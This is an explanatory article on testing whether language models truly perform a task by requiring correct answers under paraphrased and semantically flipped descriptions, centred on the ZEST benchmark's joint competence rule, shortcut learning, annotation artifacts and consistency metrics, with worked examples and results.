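# Testing whether a language model has solved a task by requiring correct answers under paraphrased and flipped descriptions

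## Tasks, descriptions and shortcuts

Requiring correct answers under paraphrased and flipped descriptions is a way to check that a language model performs the task in its instructions, not a simpler task with the same answers on the test. The evaluator either rewords the instructions or makes a small edit that changes the task. The model gets credit only if it answers correctly under both the original and the altered wording. The rule dates from the 2020 ZEST benchmark, a collection of tasks that models must perform from written descriptions. It adapts an idea from contrast sets, which make small edits to the test material and leave the instructions unchanged.

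### The task, its description and the input

*Learning from Task Descriptions* (Weller et al., 2020), which introduced ZEST, defines a task as a set of allowable inputs, a set of allowable outputs, and a probability distribution p(x, y) over pairs of input x and output y. That distribution splits into p(x), how often each input occurs, and p(y|x), the rule that takes each input to its correct answer. In everyday use, "the task" means this rule, and the description is text that states it.

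One example of a task is to answer "yes" for a favourable film review and "no" for any other. The description is the question "Is this review positive?" and the input is the text of one review. "Does the reviewer like the film?" is a paraphrase because it describes the same task in other words. "Is this review negative?" is a semantic flip because changing one word has made the question describe a different task.

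In ordinary supervised learning, only the human annotators use the task description. They read it and label thousands of reviews, and the labelled pairs then represent the task, as Weller and colleagues point out. A classifier trained on those pairs doesn't need the description. A language model receives the description in its prompt, but if every test item has the same description, a model can get a perfect score even if its answers don't depend on it.

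### Shortcuts and decision boundaries

A shortcut is a rule that is simpler than the intended task but still gives correct answers on the test data. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes were elsewhere, because it had learned the positions. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). A test built from pictures of the same kind can't distinguish these rules, since they all give the same answers on it.

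The concept of a decision boundary makes this more exact. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a partition of a space into labels, which amounts to a list of every possible input with its answer. Textbooks usually define it as the surface between the regions. The two definitions are equivalent in a continuous space, but only the first works for text, because there is no surface to draw between one film review and the next. The task defines one partition and the model's answers define another, and a test score uses the inputs in the test set to estimate how closely the two match.

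Their illustration is a scatter of points on a plane, with two labels and a winding boundary between them. If the sample covers the plane evenly, only a rule about as complicated as the true boundary will score well. If the sample has systematic gaps, so that whole patches contain no points, a much simpler boundary separates the remaining points. Because the training and test sets both come from this sample, their points lie in the same regions, and the simple boundary scores well on both.

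As a hypothetical example, film reviews can be placed on such a plane. The horizontal axis records whether a review has more words of praise than of blame, and the vertical axis records whether the writer reverses the meaning of those words ("far from amazing", "hardly a disaster"). The positive reviews then occupy two opposite corners, so no single straight line can separate them from the negative ones. But few reviewers write this way. If 30 reviews in a test set of 1,000 do, a vertical line down the middle, which amounts to counting words of praise, classifies the other 970 correctly and scores 97%, even though it gets all 30 of those reviews wrong.

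### The SNLI case

The best-known real example comes from natural language inference. In this task, a system gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The crowd workers who helped build SNLI, a large 2015 dataset for this task, received a photo caption as the premise and wrote three hypotheses for it, one for each label.

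The workers' habits made many labels predictable from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses. It picked the right label 67.0% of the time, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so a classifier that never saw the premise could not have been doing inference. The researchers called the patterns it relied on "annotation artifacts" and traced many of them to shortcuts for writing hypotheses quickly. For a safe entailment, workers could replace "dog" with "animal" or delete a few words. For a neutral sentence, they could add a purpose ("to catch a stick"). For a contradiction, they could say that the person is sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. The worked example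 in the workers' guidelines used several of these shortcuts and probably primed the workers to do the same.

The result was the same kind of gap as in the two-dimensional picture. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" are fairly common in contradictions but almost never occur in entailment examples, in either the training set or the test set. Nothing in the meaning of "cat" rules out entailment. No individual example is wrong, and Gururangan and colleagues stress that the problem is in the sample as a whole.

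To gauge how much leading models relied on these artifacts, the same study split the test set into easy items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones, for an overall 86.5%. The overall score therefore considerably overstated how well the model could do the task. But 72.7% is still far better than guessing among three labels, so the model had learned more than the artifacts. A parallel paper, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), also found single words that could reveal the label without the premise.

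The problem also appears in datasets made after 2018 and in data not written by crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found hypothesis-only artifacts in inference data written by language models. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) took TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and computed six surface features of each answer, such as its length and its number of negations. Using only those features, without the questions, they could tell right answers from wrong ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Part of this reflects the subject matter, since the questions concern popular misconceptions and an answer containing "no" is often true. The length difference in HaluEval QA, a benchmark for detecting made-up answers, is harder to justify. Its made-up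 answers average 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3.

A good score from partial input shows that a shortcut may exist, but not that a given model uses one. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave reasoning models only the answer options of multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on a set of school science items. The written reasoning of three other models showed some shallow tricks, but more often an attempt to infer the missing question. When the models guessed a question, the guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if they then picked the right option, and 9% of the time if they picked a wrong one. Inferring a question from its answer options is more than a shallow trick, though the test was not designed to measure it.

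### Why a larger test set does not help

The natural response to a misleading sample is to collect a bigger one. It fails if the new data come from the same process, and a little arithmetic from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, shows why. Start with a pool of reviews in which the word "amazing" carries no information: of the reviews that contain it, half are positive and half negative. Suppose that whoever collects the data throws out a negative "amazing" review with probability r and draws another in its place. All of the positive half survives, along with a fraction 1 − r of the negative half. The share of positives among the "amazing" reviews becomes

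(1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1 / (2 − r).

The share is two thirds when r is 0.5 and 91% when r is 0.9. The formula doesn't depend on the number of reviews, which affects only the sampling error. When r is 0.5, a set with 100 "amazing" reviews will show a share of about 67%, give or take 5 points, and a set with 10,000 will show 67%, give or take half a point. A model that answers "yes" whenever a review contains "amazing" therefore gets the same undeserved credit from either set.

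The argument depends on the strong assumption that no single word should carry information about the answer. Real reviews containing "amazing" do tend to be positive, and the paper grants that relying on the word is sensible if the aim is only to sort film reviews. Relying on it becomes a fault when someone takes the score as evidence that the model understands how people express approval. Whether a rule is a shortcut therefore depends partly on what the evaluator wants to claim.

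Templates and generators introduce shortcuts, as human habits do. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, examined VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about video in which the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". They trained a video model on 10,000 new questions from the same templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so nearly all of the gain was possible without seeing the video. Testing the model on another 10,000 questions from those templates would hardly have revealed this.

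How a benchmark's items are sampled matters, and common practice is weak. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 12.3% took their items solely from readily available data, while another 27.0% did so in part. They say that a small, well-designed set can be a more valid measure than a large one, and recommend including items that vary the phrasing.

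### What should happen when the description changes

A test can leave gaps in the descriptions it covers as well as in the inputs. If it uses one description per task, it covers only one of the many instructions a user might give, and a model can do well without using the instructions. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx", left the rest of the context in place, and told the models that they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld (a simulated household), 94.6% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 36.7% in ScienceWorld (a simulated laboratory). In ALFWorld, it acted 99.7% of the time when the situation suggested an obvious next move, compared with 28.9% when a real choice was still open. An ordinary success rate would not reveal this behavior, because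 an obvious next move is often the right one.

Varying the description while holding the input fixed directly tests whether the response depends on the description. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) explain that any difference between responses to their paired instructions reflects the instruction, since the input has not changed. For the film-review task, the correct answers to three invented reviews are as follows.

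| Review | "Is this review positive?" | "Does the reviewer like the film?" | "Is this review negative?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazing from the first scene to the last." | yes | yes | no |
| "Far from the amazing film on the posters." | no | no | yes |
| "It runs for two hours and opens on Friday." | no | no | no |

The paraphrase leaves every answer unchanged. Under the flip, the answers follow the new meaning, but not all of them reverse. The third review is neither positive nor negative, so "no" is correct both times. Unchanged answers are more common when the flip is not a negation. One ZEST description asks "Can I hike to a waterfall at this national park?" and its flip asks about a canyon. For a park with trails to both, the answer to both questions is "yes", so a model that reversed its answer at every flip would get one of them wrong.

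### Two meanings of "consistency"

Researchers often describe work of this kind as measuring consistency, but Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no commonly agreed definition of the term. Two meanings matter for paraphrases and flips. Agreement means that the model gives the same answer to several versions of a question, whether or not that answer is right. Joint correctness means that the model answers every version correctly.

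Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, measured both consistency and accuracy and found that the two can differ widely. They had models complete factual sentences in several wordings, such as "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on". A baseline that always gave the most common answer for the type of fact was 100% consistent but correct only 23.1% of the time. BERT-large, a language model of that period, gave the same answer for 61.1% of pairs of wordings and was correct on 48.1% of the original wordings, but it got every wording of a fact right in only 29.5% of cases. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reported that rewording changed whether the answer was correct for up to 23% of questions. Up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting answers, which do not affect accuracy when they are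 all wrong.

Plain agreement is the wrong requirement for flips, as the table shows. The survey lists a substitute, negational consistency, under which a model should give opposite answers to texts with opposite meanings. A model can meet this requirement and still be wrong. For example, if it calls the first review in the table "not positive" and then "negative", it is consistent in this sense, but both answers are incorrect.

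Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, call the term "consistency" "overloaded" and use it for joint correctness, which is the number of groups in which every answer is right divided by the total number of groups. The ZEST rule is a measure of this kind because it requires correct answers under each description. If a question has a single right answer, meeting this requirement also guarantees that the answers under different paraphrases agree.

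## The ZEST rule: competent on both descriptions or not at all

In ZEST, short for "zero-shot learning from task descriptions", the model gets no labelled examples of the tasks in the test. Weller and colleagues had in mind users such as someone planning a camping trip, who might want the name and location of every campground mentioned in a pile of documents. A question like that describes a task because it applies to many passages, whereas most questions in reading tests make sense for only one.

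### The data

The dataset has 1,251 task descriptions, all written as questions, about US presidents, dog breeds and US national parks. Each description comes with about 20 passages of roughly 120 words, making 25,026 description-passage pairs. The correct answer can be "yes", "no", text from the passage, or "NA" if the passage does not answer the question. In the test set, "NA" is correct for 62% of the pairs.

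Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote the base descriptions before anyone had collected passages, so the wording of a passage could not influence the wording of a question. After removing duplicates, Weller and colleagues had about 100 base descriptions per subject. They put half in the test set, 40% in the training set and 10% in a development set for tuning. Other workers then wrote four kinds of variant.

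| Kind | What the workers did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Wrote a question that could apply to any park, president or breed | "Can I hike to a waterfall at this national park?" |
| Paraphrase | Changed the wording and kept the meaning | "Is there a waterfall to hike to at this national park?" |
| Semantic flip | Kept as much of the wording as possible but made a slight change that altered the meaning | "Can I hike to a canyon at this national park?" |
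| Composition | Picked two of three random base questions and combined them | A question about the best time of year to see a park's popular waterfalls |
| Output structure | Expanded a base question into several linked parts, which the model must answer with a structured record | "What waterfall hikes are there in this national park and are they wheelchair accessible?" |

The joint rule applies only to paraphrases and flips. Every variant is in the same part of the dataset as its base, so no test flip has its base in the training set. But the training set has its own pairs of bases and flips, so a model trained on it gets some practice at telling near-identical descriptions apart.

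The passages came from web searches restricted to a few sites, such as Wikipedia's dog breed pages and the national parks' website. These searches return near misses as well as answers. In the copy of the data at Hugging Face, which hosts public datasets, the question in one composition is whether a park's bears are active all year. One of its passages is about beavers, but a model that matched words would still find plenty of matches, because the beavers live along "year-round streams" and "may become less active in winter".

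Three workers answered each pair. Weller and colleagues used the majority answer as the reference for yes-or-no questions. For questions with text answers, they used the answer that appeared within the other workers' answers, which favoured short answers.

### From one answer to a competence score

Each answer first gets an overlap score s between 0 and 1 for how closely its words match the reference, because some answers, such as a list of trout species, can be partly right.

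The next step combines the answers for one task into an F1 score, a standard measure that balances two kinds of error. Precision is the sum of the overlap scores divided by m, the number of passages for which the model gave an answer other than "NA". Recall is the same sum divided by g, the number of passages that really have an answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If S is the sum of the overlap scores, it simplifies to

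F1 = 2S / (m + g).

Correct "NA" answers add nothing to S and only keep m from growing. A model that always answered "NA" would be right on 62% of the test pairs but would score zero on any task where at least one passage has an answer.

In an invented task, 8 of 20 passages have an answer. The model answers 9 of the 20. Six of its answers are completely right, one is half right, and two should have been "NA". It misses the remaining passage that has an answer. S is then 6.5 and F1 is 13/17, or 76%.

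The third step applies a threshold T. The model counts as competent at the task if its F1 is at least T, and competence at T, written C@T, is the share of tasks for which this holds:

C@T = (number of tasks with F1 ≥ T) / (number of tasks).

The model in the example is competent at 75 but not at 90. The higher threshold allows few errors. On a task with eight real answers, one missed answer gives an F1 of 93% and one unwanted answer gives 94%, so a model with either error still passes. But answering "no" where "yes" is right gives 87.5%, which fails. With only about 20 passages per task, one answer often determines whether a model counts as competent.

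The usual alternative is to average over all the answers, but an average can hide the difference between doing some tasks well and doing all of them badly. Finlayson, Richardson and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes Instruction Learning Hard?* that a model with 90% accuracy on one task and 50% on another has the same average as a model with 70% on both. Someone who needs a task done can use a model that is 90% accurate on it, but probably not one that is 70% accurate.

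The last step is the joint rule, adapted from contrast sets. A base task earns credit based on its own F1. A paraphrase or flip earns credit only if both its own F1 and the F1 of its base reach T. Weller and colleagues use this rule so that the model gets no credit for "artificially simple decision boundaries that only accidentally solve the task". A decision boundary that happens to fit the base description's passages is less likely to also fit another set of requirements.

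The rule pairs results by whole task rather than by passage. The model has to clear the threshold under both descriptions, but it can get different passages wrong under each.

### Four invented pairs

Suppose a model gets the following F1 scores on four base tasks and their flips, and the threshold is 90.

| Base and flip | Base F1 | Flip F1 | Base passes | Flip passes alone | Flip gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
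| Hike to a waterfall / a canyon | 95 | 92 | yes | yes | yes |
| President served in the army / the navy | 93 | 41 | yes | no | no |
| Breed is good with children / with cats | 88 | 94 | no | yes | no |
| Which fish live in the park / which birds | 62 | 58 | no | no | no |

C@90 is 50% for the base tasks. It would also be 50% for the flips if they were scored separately, but the joint rule lowers it to 25%. Over all eight descriptions, the joint rule lowers C@90 from 50% (four of eight) to 37.5% (three of eight).

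The rule is meant for cases like the second pair. Perhaps the model says "yes" whenever a president had any military career, which works well enough for the army question. But the flip would have failed without the rule, and the base keeps its credit because the rule never takes credit away from a base task. The rule changes the outcome only in the third pair, where the model handled the flip well but fell two points short on the base. That may be a sign of a shortcut that suits questions about cats, or it may equally be the result of one unlucky answer.

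The threshold also affects the score. At 75, three of the four bases pass and the third pair now earns credit, so the flips score 50%.

### What the models of 2020 scored

Weller and colleagues fine-tuned the language models BART-large (406 million parameters) and T5-11B (11 billion) on the training tasks. The best version of T5, which was also trained on four other question-answering datasets, had a C@90 of 12% on the test set, and BART-large had 4%. One of the paper's authors answered 55 of the test tasks and reached 42%. The breakdown for the best T5 and for that person is as follows, in percent.

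| Kind | T5 mean F1 | T5 C@75 | T5 C@90 | Human mean F1 | Human C@75 | Human C@90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 43 | 22 | 88 | 85 | 54 |
| Paraphrase | 56 | 32 | 16 | 85 | 75 | 50 |
| Composition | 65 | 41 | 15 | 79 | 67 | 44 |
| Semantic flip | 47 | 18 | 5 | 68 | 50 | 40 |
| Output structure | 47 | 10 | 3 | 51 | 30 | 20 |
| Overall | 56 | 28 | 12 | 74 | 61 | 42 |

The human column is a better standard for judging models than 100%. Someone who helped design the dataset agreed with the reference answers closely enough to pass at 90 on only 54% of the base tasks, so much of what a model loses at that threshold must come from ambiguous questions and debatable references. The human estimate is rough, though, because 55 tasks over five kinds is eleven per kind on average, and a single task changes a row by about nine points. The paper also does not say whether the 55 tasks included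 the base of every paraphrase and flip, which the joint rule requires.

Weller and colleagues also trained T5 on partial data to look for artifacts like those in SNLI. Given only the passages, it answered "NA" every time. Its C@90 on the development set was 1%, because one task there has no answer in any of its passages and counts as passed by convention. Given only the questions, it reached 7%, against 12% for the same model with full data. They conclude that a model needs both parts to do well, which is consistent with the mean F1 scores of 12% for questions alone and 56% for the full data.

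The 7% is still more than half of the full model's C@90. A model that cannot see the passage has to give the same answer to all 20 passages of a task. By the formula above, a constant "yes" reaches an F1 of 90% only if "yes" is correct for at least 17 of them. So about eight of the 114 development tasks had nearly uniform answers that T5 could guess from the question. The joint rule does little to prevent this, because a model that always answers "yes" passes both a base task and its flip if "yes" is correct for almost every passage in each. The paper reports only the overall figure for this experiment, so we don't know how many of the eight were paraphrases or flips.

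In 37 of 100 sampled errors, the full model answered a question that the passage did not settle. For example, T5 answered "yes" when asked whether a park's volcanoes are dormant, though the passage only defined the word "dormant". In another 30 errors, the model failed to find an answer that was in the passage.

### Later results

Ye and Ren (2021), in *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description*, tried to improve on these scores with a method called Hypter. One of their concerns was that paraphrasing a description might lower a model's performance. They first fine-tuned BART in the usual way and froze it. Then they trained a second network to turn each task description into adapters, which are small extra layers for BART to use on that task. Each training batch contained examples from only one task, to encourage the second network to learn tasks rather than isolated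 answers.

The gains were small. With BART-large, C@90 on the test set rose from 3.98% to 4.43%, which is about three tasks out of 599. With the smaller BART-base, it rose from 2.23% to 2.53%, while C@75 fell slightly. Over seven training runs on the development set, BART-large's average C@90 rose from 7.17% to 7.62%. The difference was statistically significant when Ye and Ren compared the runs in pairs, though each average had a standard deviation of 1.66 points, several times the gain. On the test set, BART-large improved on base tasks and paraphrases, but Ye and Ren report no improvement on flips.

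The leaderboard on the official ZEST page by Weller, Lourie and colleagues lists four systems, the newest from December 2020, and no newer model appears to have a published score. The 12% therefore applies to fine-tuned models from 2020, and we can't tell from it how current models would do.

Later researchers adopted the threshold more readily than the pairing. Ye and Ren define competence at 90 as the share of tasks with a mean F1 above 90% and leave out the joint rule, although their test scores came from the official leaderboard. Finlayson and colleagues used a threshold without pairing. Their instructions were regular expressions, formal patterns such as "a*b" (any number of a's, then a b), and the task was to decide whether a string matched the pattern. A fine-tuned model from the T5 family averaged 97.1% accuracy but reached 90% accuracy on only 89.6% of the patterns, and was perfect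 on 69.9%. Finlayson and colleagues chose patterns that all describe different sets of strings, so no two are wordings of the same task. Regular expressions would suit the ZEST rule well, since many different patterns can describe the same set and changing one character often changes the set.

### Harder tasks or a stricter rule

T5's C@90 falls from 22% on base tasks to 5% on flips. A flip is a different task, which may be harder, and it also has to satisfy the joint rule. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that the model couldn't tell a description from its flipped version.

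The mean F1 column helps a little because the joint rule does not apply to it. T5 drops from 63% on base tasks to 47% on flips, and the human drops from 88% to 68%. The human presumably noticed that the question was about a canyon and not a waterfall, so the flips are probably harder in themselves or have less reliable reference answers. T5's 16-point loss is no sign of a special weakness, because the human lost 20 points.

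The published figures are not enough to work out how much the rule adds. If T5 passed 22% of flips, the same as for base tasks, and passing one made it no more likely to pass the other, the joint rate would be 0.22 × 0.22, or 4.8%, which rounds to the 5% in the table. But the table would also show 5% if T5 passed only 5% of flips and had passed the base task in every one of those cases. Requiring both would then not lower the score below the pass rate on flips alone. Neither extreme is likely, because the mean F1 scores count against the first and the second requires a perfect overlap.

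The pass rate for flips alone is missing. With it, a reader could tell how much of the drop in score comes from the flips being harder and how much from requiring a pass on both descriptions. The invented example gave all three figures: 50% on the originals, 50% on the flips and 25% on both.

Another option is to look only at the pairs in which the model passed the base. Farajidizaji and Raina do something similar for single examples, because a raw score under a changed instruction mixes examples that a model cannot solve with examples where it ignores the change. If the base tasks that have variants are typical, T5 also passed the paraphrase for about 73% of the bases it passed (16 out of 22), but the flip for only about 23% (5 out of 22). The human figures are 93% and 74%. This is the best evidence in the table that flips gave T5 particular trouble, but it isn't conclusive, because conditioning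 on the base controls for the difficulty of the base but not of the flip. A model that only just clears the threshold on one task is also more likely to miss it on the next, whatever the wording.

The paraphrase row is easier to interpret, since a paraphrase describes the same task and is tested on the same passages. T5's mean F1 still drops by 7 points on paraphrases, and the human's by 3. Part of T5's drop may come from the search, which found passages by matching the words of the base description, so a paraphrase tends to share fewer words with them. Weller and colleagues count this as an advantage, since it makes simple word matching less useful.

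### Whether a flip shares its base's passages

In the paper's examples, the paraphrase uses the same passage as the base description, about the waterfalls at Whiskeytown, while the flip uses a different one, about a trail that winds through a canyon. What the rule can detect depends on whether the whole dataset follows this pattern.

The evidence suggests but does not prove that a flip gets different passages from its base task. Weller and colleagues state that they hold the passage fixed for paraphrases, but they don't say this about flips. According to their appendix, they used each task description, minus its common words, as a search query. Taken literally, this would give every flip its own passages, but it would also give every paraphrase its own passages, which contradicts the main text. The appendix therefore cannot be exact about all five kinds of task. Comparing each flip's passages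 with those of its base could settle the question, and the public data makes this possible. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "ZEST"* lists the passage, the task and the tasks it derives from for every row.

If flips have their own passages, the rule is weaker against a model that ignores the changed word. A model might treat both the waterfall question and the canyon question as "Is there a hike to something scenic?" It would then answer wrongly only when a passage describes a hike to some other sight and none to the one in the question. If few passages in either set are like this, the model passes both tasks and earns full credit without ever distinguishing a waterfall from a canyon.

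Using the same passages for both descriptions would reveal this failure. Suppose the Whiskeytown passage mentions no canyon. The model would answer "yes" to both questions about it, and the second "yes" would be wrong. Every passage for which the two descriptions have different answers would reveal the failure, whereas separate passages reveal it only where the search happened to return a suitable near miss.

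A model that uses a cruder shortcut, answering "yes" whenever the passage contains the word "waterfall", will do badly on the canyon question with either design's passages.

Separate passages also make a failure harder to explain. A low score on the flip may mean that the model misread the question, or only that the new passages were harder to read. Either could explain the gap in mean F1 between base tasks and flips.

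Separate passages still have a practical advantage. Pages found by searching for waterfalls may seldom mention canyons, so "NA" would be the right answer to the canyon question for most or all of them. If only a few passages have a real answer, F1 becomes erratic, and if none do, a model that always answers "NA" passes. Flipping the description on shared passages works well only if someone has chosen passages that contain enough information about both descriptions.

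## Which shortcuts a paraphrase or a flip can expose

Suppose an evaluator has 100 film reviews, 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable. For each review, a model answers "yes" or "no" to the base description "Is this review positive?", the paraphrase "Does the reviewer like the film?" and the flip "Is this review negative?". Because none of the reviews is neutral, the flip reverses all 100 correct answers.

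The table below compares four invented models. The blind model judges reviews perfectly but ignores the description, so it answers "yes" to every favourable review whatever the question is. The keyword model looks for "positive" or "negative" in the description. It answers correctly if it finds either word and otherwise answers "no" to every review. The guesser picks "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the follower does what the description says. The last two columns give the share of reviews that each model gets right under both descriptions.

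| Model | Base | Paraphrase | Flip | Base and paraphrase | Base and flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Keyword | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Guesser (on average) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Follower | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The base description alone can't distinguish the blind model, the keyword model and the follower. The paraphrase exposes the keyword model, which depends on certain words, but not the blind model, whose answers never depended on the wording. The blind model would therefore get full marks on a test made only of paraphrases, even though it never uses the question. The flip exposes the blind model, but the keyword model still passes because the flipped description happens to contain the other word it relies on.

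The reasoning behind the flip goes back at least to the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense that Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. It uses pairs of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "large". The test-taker must say what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, explain that any clue that doesn't depend on the changed word gives the same answer for both sentences, so that answer is wrong for one of them. The schemas change the input rather than the description, but the same argument applies to flipped descriptions.

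### Scoring below chance

The blind model's joint score of 0% on the flip is worse than the guesser's 25%, although both models average 50% over the two descriptions. Judging reviews more accurately wouldn't raise its joint score, because it gives each review the same answer under both descriptions, and that answer is correct for only one of them. If it judged 80 of the 100 reviews correctly, it would score 80% on the base and 20% on the flip, but its joint score would still be 0%.

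Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, give a formula that covers both cases. If a and b are the accuracies on the two versions, then

joint score = ab + c,

where c is the covariance between being right on one version and being right on the other. For the guesser c is zero, which leaves 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. For the blind model with 80% and 20%, ab is 16% and c is −16%. A joint score well below ab means that the model tends to be right on one version when it is wrong on the other, as a model that ignores the change would be.

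Each of their own pairs consisted of two nearly identical logical formulas, one satisfiable (some assignment of true and false makes it true) and one not. Always answering "satisfiable" gives 50% accuracy and a joint score of 0%. With 25 or more variables, models not built for reasoning were around 50% accurate, but their joint scores were typically below 20%. Guessing explains this pattern less well than the bias toward "satisfiable" that the researchers had already seen in these models.

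More recent models can show the same pattern. In *ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026), each question describes a synthetic dataset and three ways of training a neural network on it, and asks which will work best. One part of the study used 25 pairs of questions that differed only in the dataset and had different correct answers. Claude Opus 5 chose the same option both times in all 25 pairs, so it got no pair fully right, although it answered 48% of the questions correctly. Guessing would average 11% of pairs and 33% of questions. Seven of the 13 language models got no pair fully right. With so few pairs, a guesser would also get none right about one time in 20, so Claude Opus 5's 25 identical choices are much stronger evidence of the pattern than its score of zero pairs.

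The models failed to act on the dataset rather than on a task description, and they may have read it without being able to work out its effect. Identical answers show only that the change made no difference to the output. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) describes open-weight models that complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". The word "cannot" typically weakened their preference for the wrong answer, but other components of the network outweighed this effect. "Ignoring the description" therefore refers to a model's answers, and the model may still have registered the changed word internally.

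### How much a flip has to change

Many flips leave some answers as they were, which gives a blind model room to pass. How much room it has depends on the threshold. Suppose the base and the flip share N inputs, and their correct answers differ on a fraction d of them. The blind model gives each input one answer. On the dN inputs where the correct answers differ, it can be right under only one description. On the other (1 − d)N it can be right under both. Out of 2N answers, the number it gets right is therefore at most

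2(1 − d)N + dN = (2 − d)N,

and the average of its two accuracies is at most 1 − d/2. If both accuracies are at least T, so is their average. The model can therefore pass both only if

T ≤ 1 − d/2.

Put the other way round, a flip is certain to exclude every blind model if d is greater than 2(1 − T).

| Accuracy threshold | Share of answers the flip must change | With 20 shared inputs |
|---|---|---|
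| 75% | more than 50% | at least 11 |
| 90% | more than 20% | at least 5 |
| 95% | more than 10% | at least 3 |

Before running any model, an evaluator can use the reference answers to check how many answers a flip changes. This is worth doing at a lenient threshold such as 75%, where even a flip that changes half the answers is not guaranteed to expose a shortcut.

A plausible shortcut can pass both a task and its flip. Suppose that among 100 parks, 10 have a hike to a waterfall but none to a canyon, 10 have the reverse, and the rest have both or neither. A model that answers "yes" whenever there is a hike to either sight makes 10 mistakes on the waterfall question and 10 on the canyon question, so it passes both at 90% without distinguishing waterfalls from canyons. A model that always answers the waterfall question, even when asked about canyons, is easier to catch because it makes all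 20 of its mistakes on the flip and scores 80% there.

Pairing the answers input by input is stricter than pairing whole tasks. A blind model can't get both answers right on an input where the correct answers differ, so its joint score is at most 1 − d, or 80% in the parks example. A score above that limit shows that the description affects the model's answers.

The threshold condition holds for accuracy but not directly for ZEST's F1 score, which gives no credit for a correct "NA". Suppose that 14 of 20 shared passages have the same answer under both descriptions, three have an answer only under the base, and three only under the flip. The flip changes 30% of the correct answers, which should be enough to make a blind model fail at a threshold of 90%. But a blind model that gives an answer for all 20 passages gets 17 right under each description, so its accuracy is 85% while its F1 is 2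 × 17 / (20 + 17), or 92%, which passes.

When most passages have no answer, as in ZEST, F1 can be the stricter measure. Suppose six passages have an answer under both descriptions, two only under the base, two only under the flip and ten under neither. A blind model that answers the ten passages with an answer under at least one description has an accuracy of 90% but an F1 of 89%. F1 depends on how many passages the two descriptions disagree on, relative to the number with answers. Neither calculation applies if the flip has its own passages, because then no passage has two correct answers to compare.

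### Shortcuts that pass both

Now suppose the flip is "Is this review not positive?" A model could judge each review and reverse its answer whenever the description contains "not". It would score 100% on the base, the paraphrase and the flip, just like the follower. Other descriptions of the same 100 reviews would expose it.

| Description | Relation to the base | Score of the "not" rule |
|---|---|---|
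| "Is this review not positive?" | flip | 100% |
| "Is this review negative?" | flip | 0% |
| "Is this review positive or not?" | paraphrase | 0% |
| "Is it false that this review is not positive?" | paraphrase | 0% |

Some real models do something related. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied four open-weight models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", in cases where the model gave a suitable alternative. The negation shifted the model's internal state in much the same direction whatever the question was. In Gemma 3-12B, one of the four, subtracting that shift brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. After the negation shift, later components of the model weakened the original answer ("Madrid") and strengthened a default answer of the same type ("Paris").

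With only two possible answers, weakening one amounts to choosing the other, so this mechanism would often act like the "not" rule. It is broader than a search for one word, since the tests also used "n't", "never" and "by no means". It is also unreliable, as the eight models tested repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of the cases they had got right without the negation.

Some shortcuts use both the description and the input. In the national parks example, a model could take the main noun from the description and answer "yes" if the passage contains it. This works for the waterfall question, for any paraphrase that keeps the word "waterfall", and for the canyon question. It fails only when the passage contains the word but the answer is "no", such as when the passage says that the nearest canyon is outside the park.

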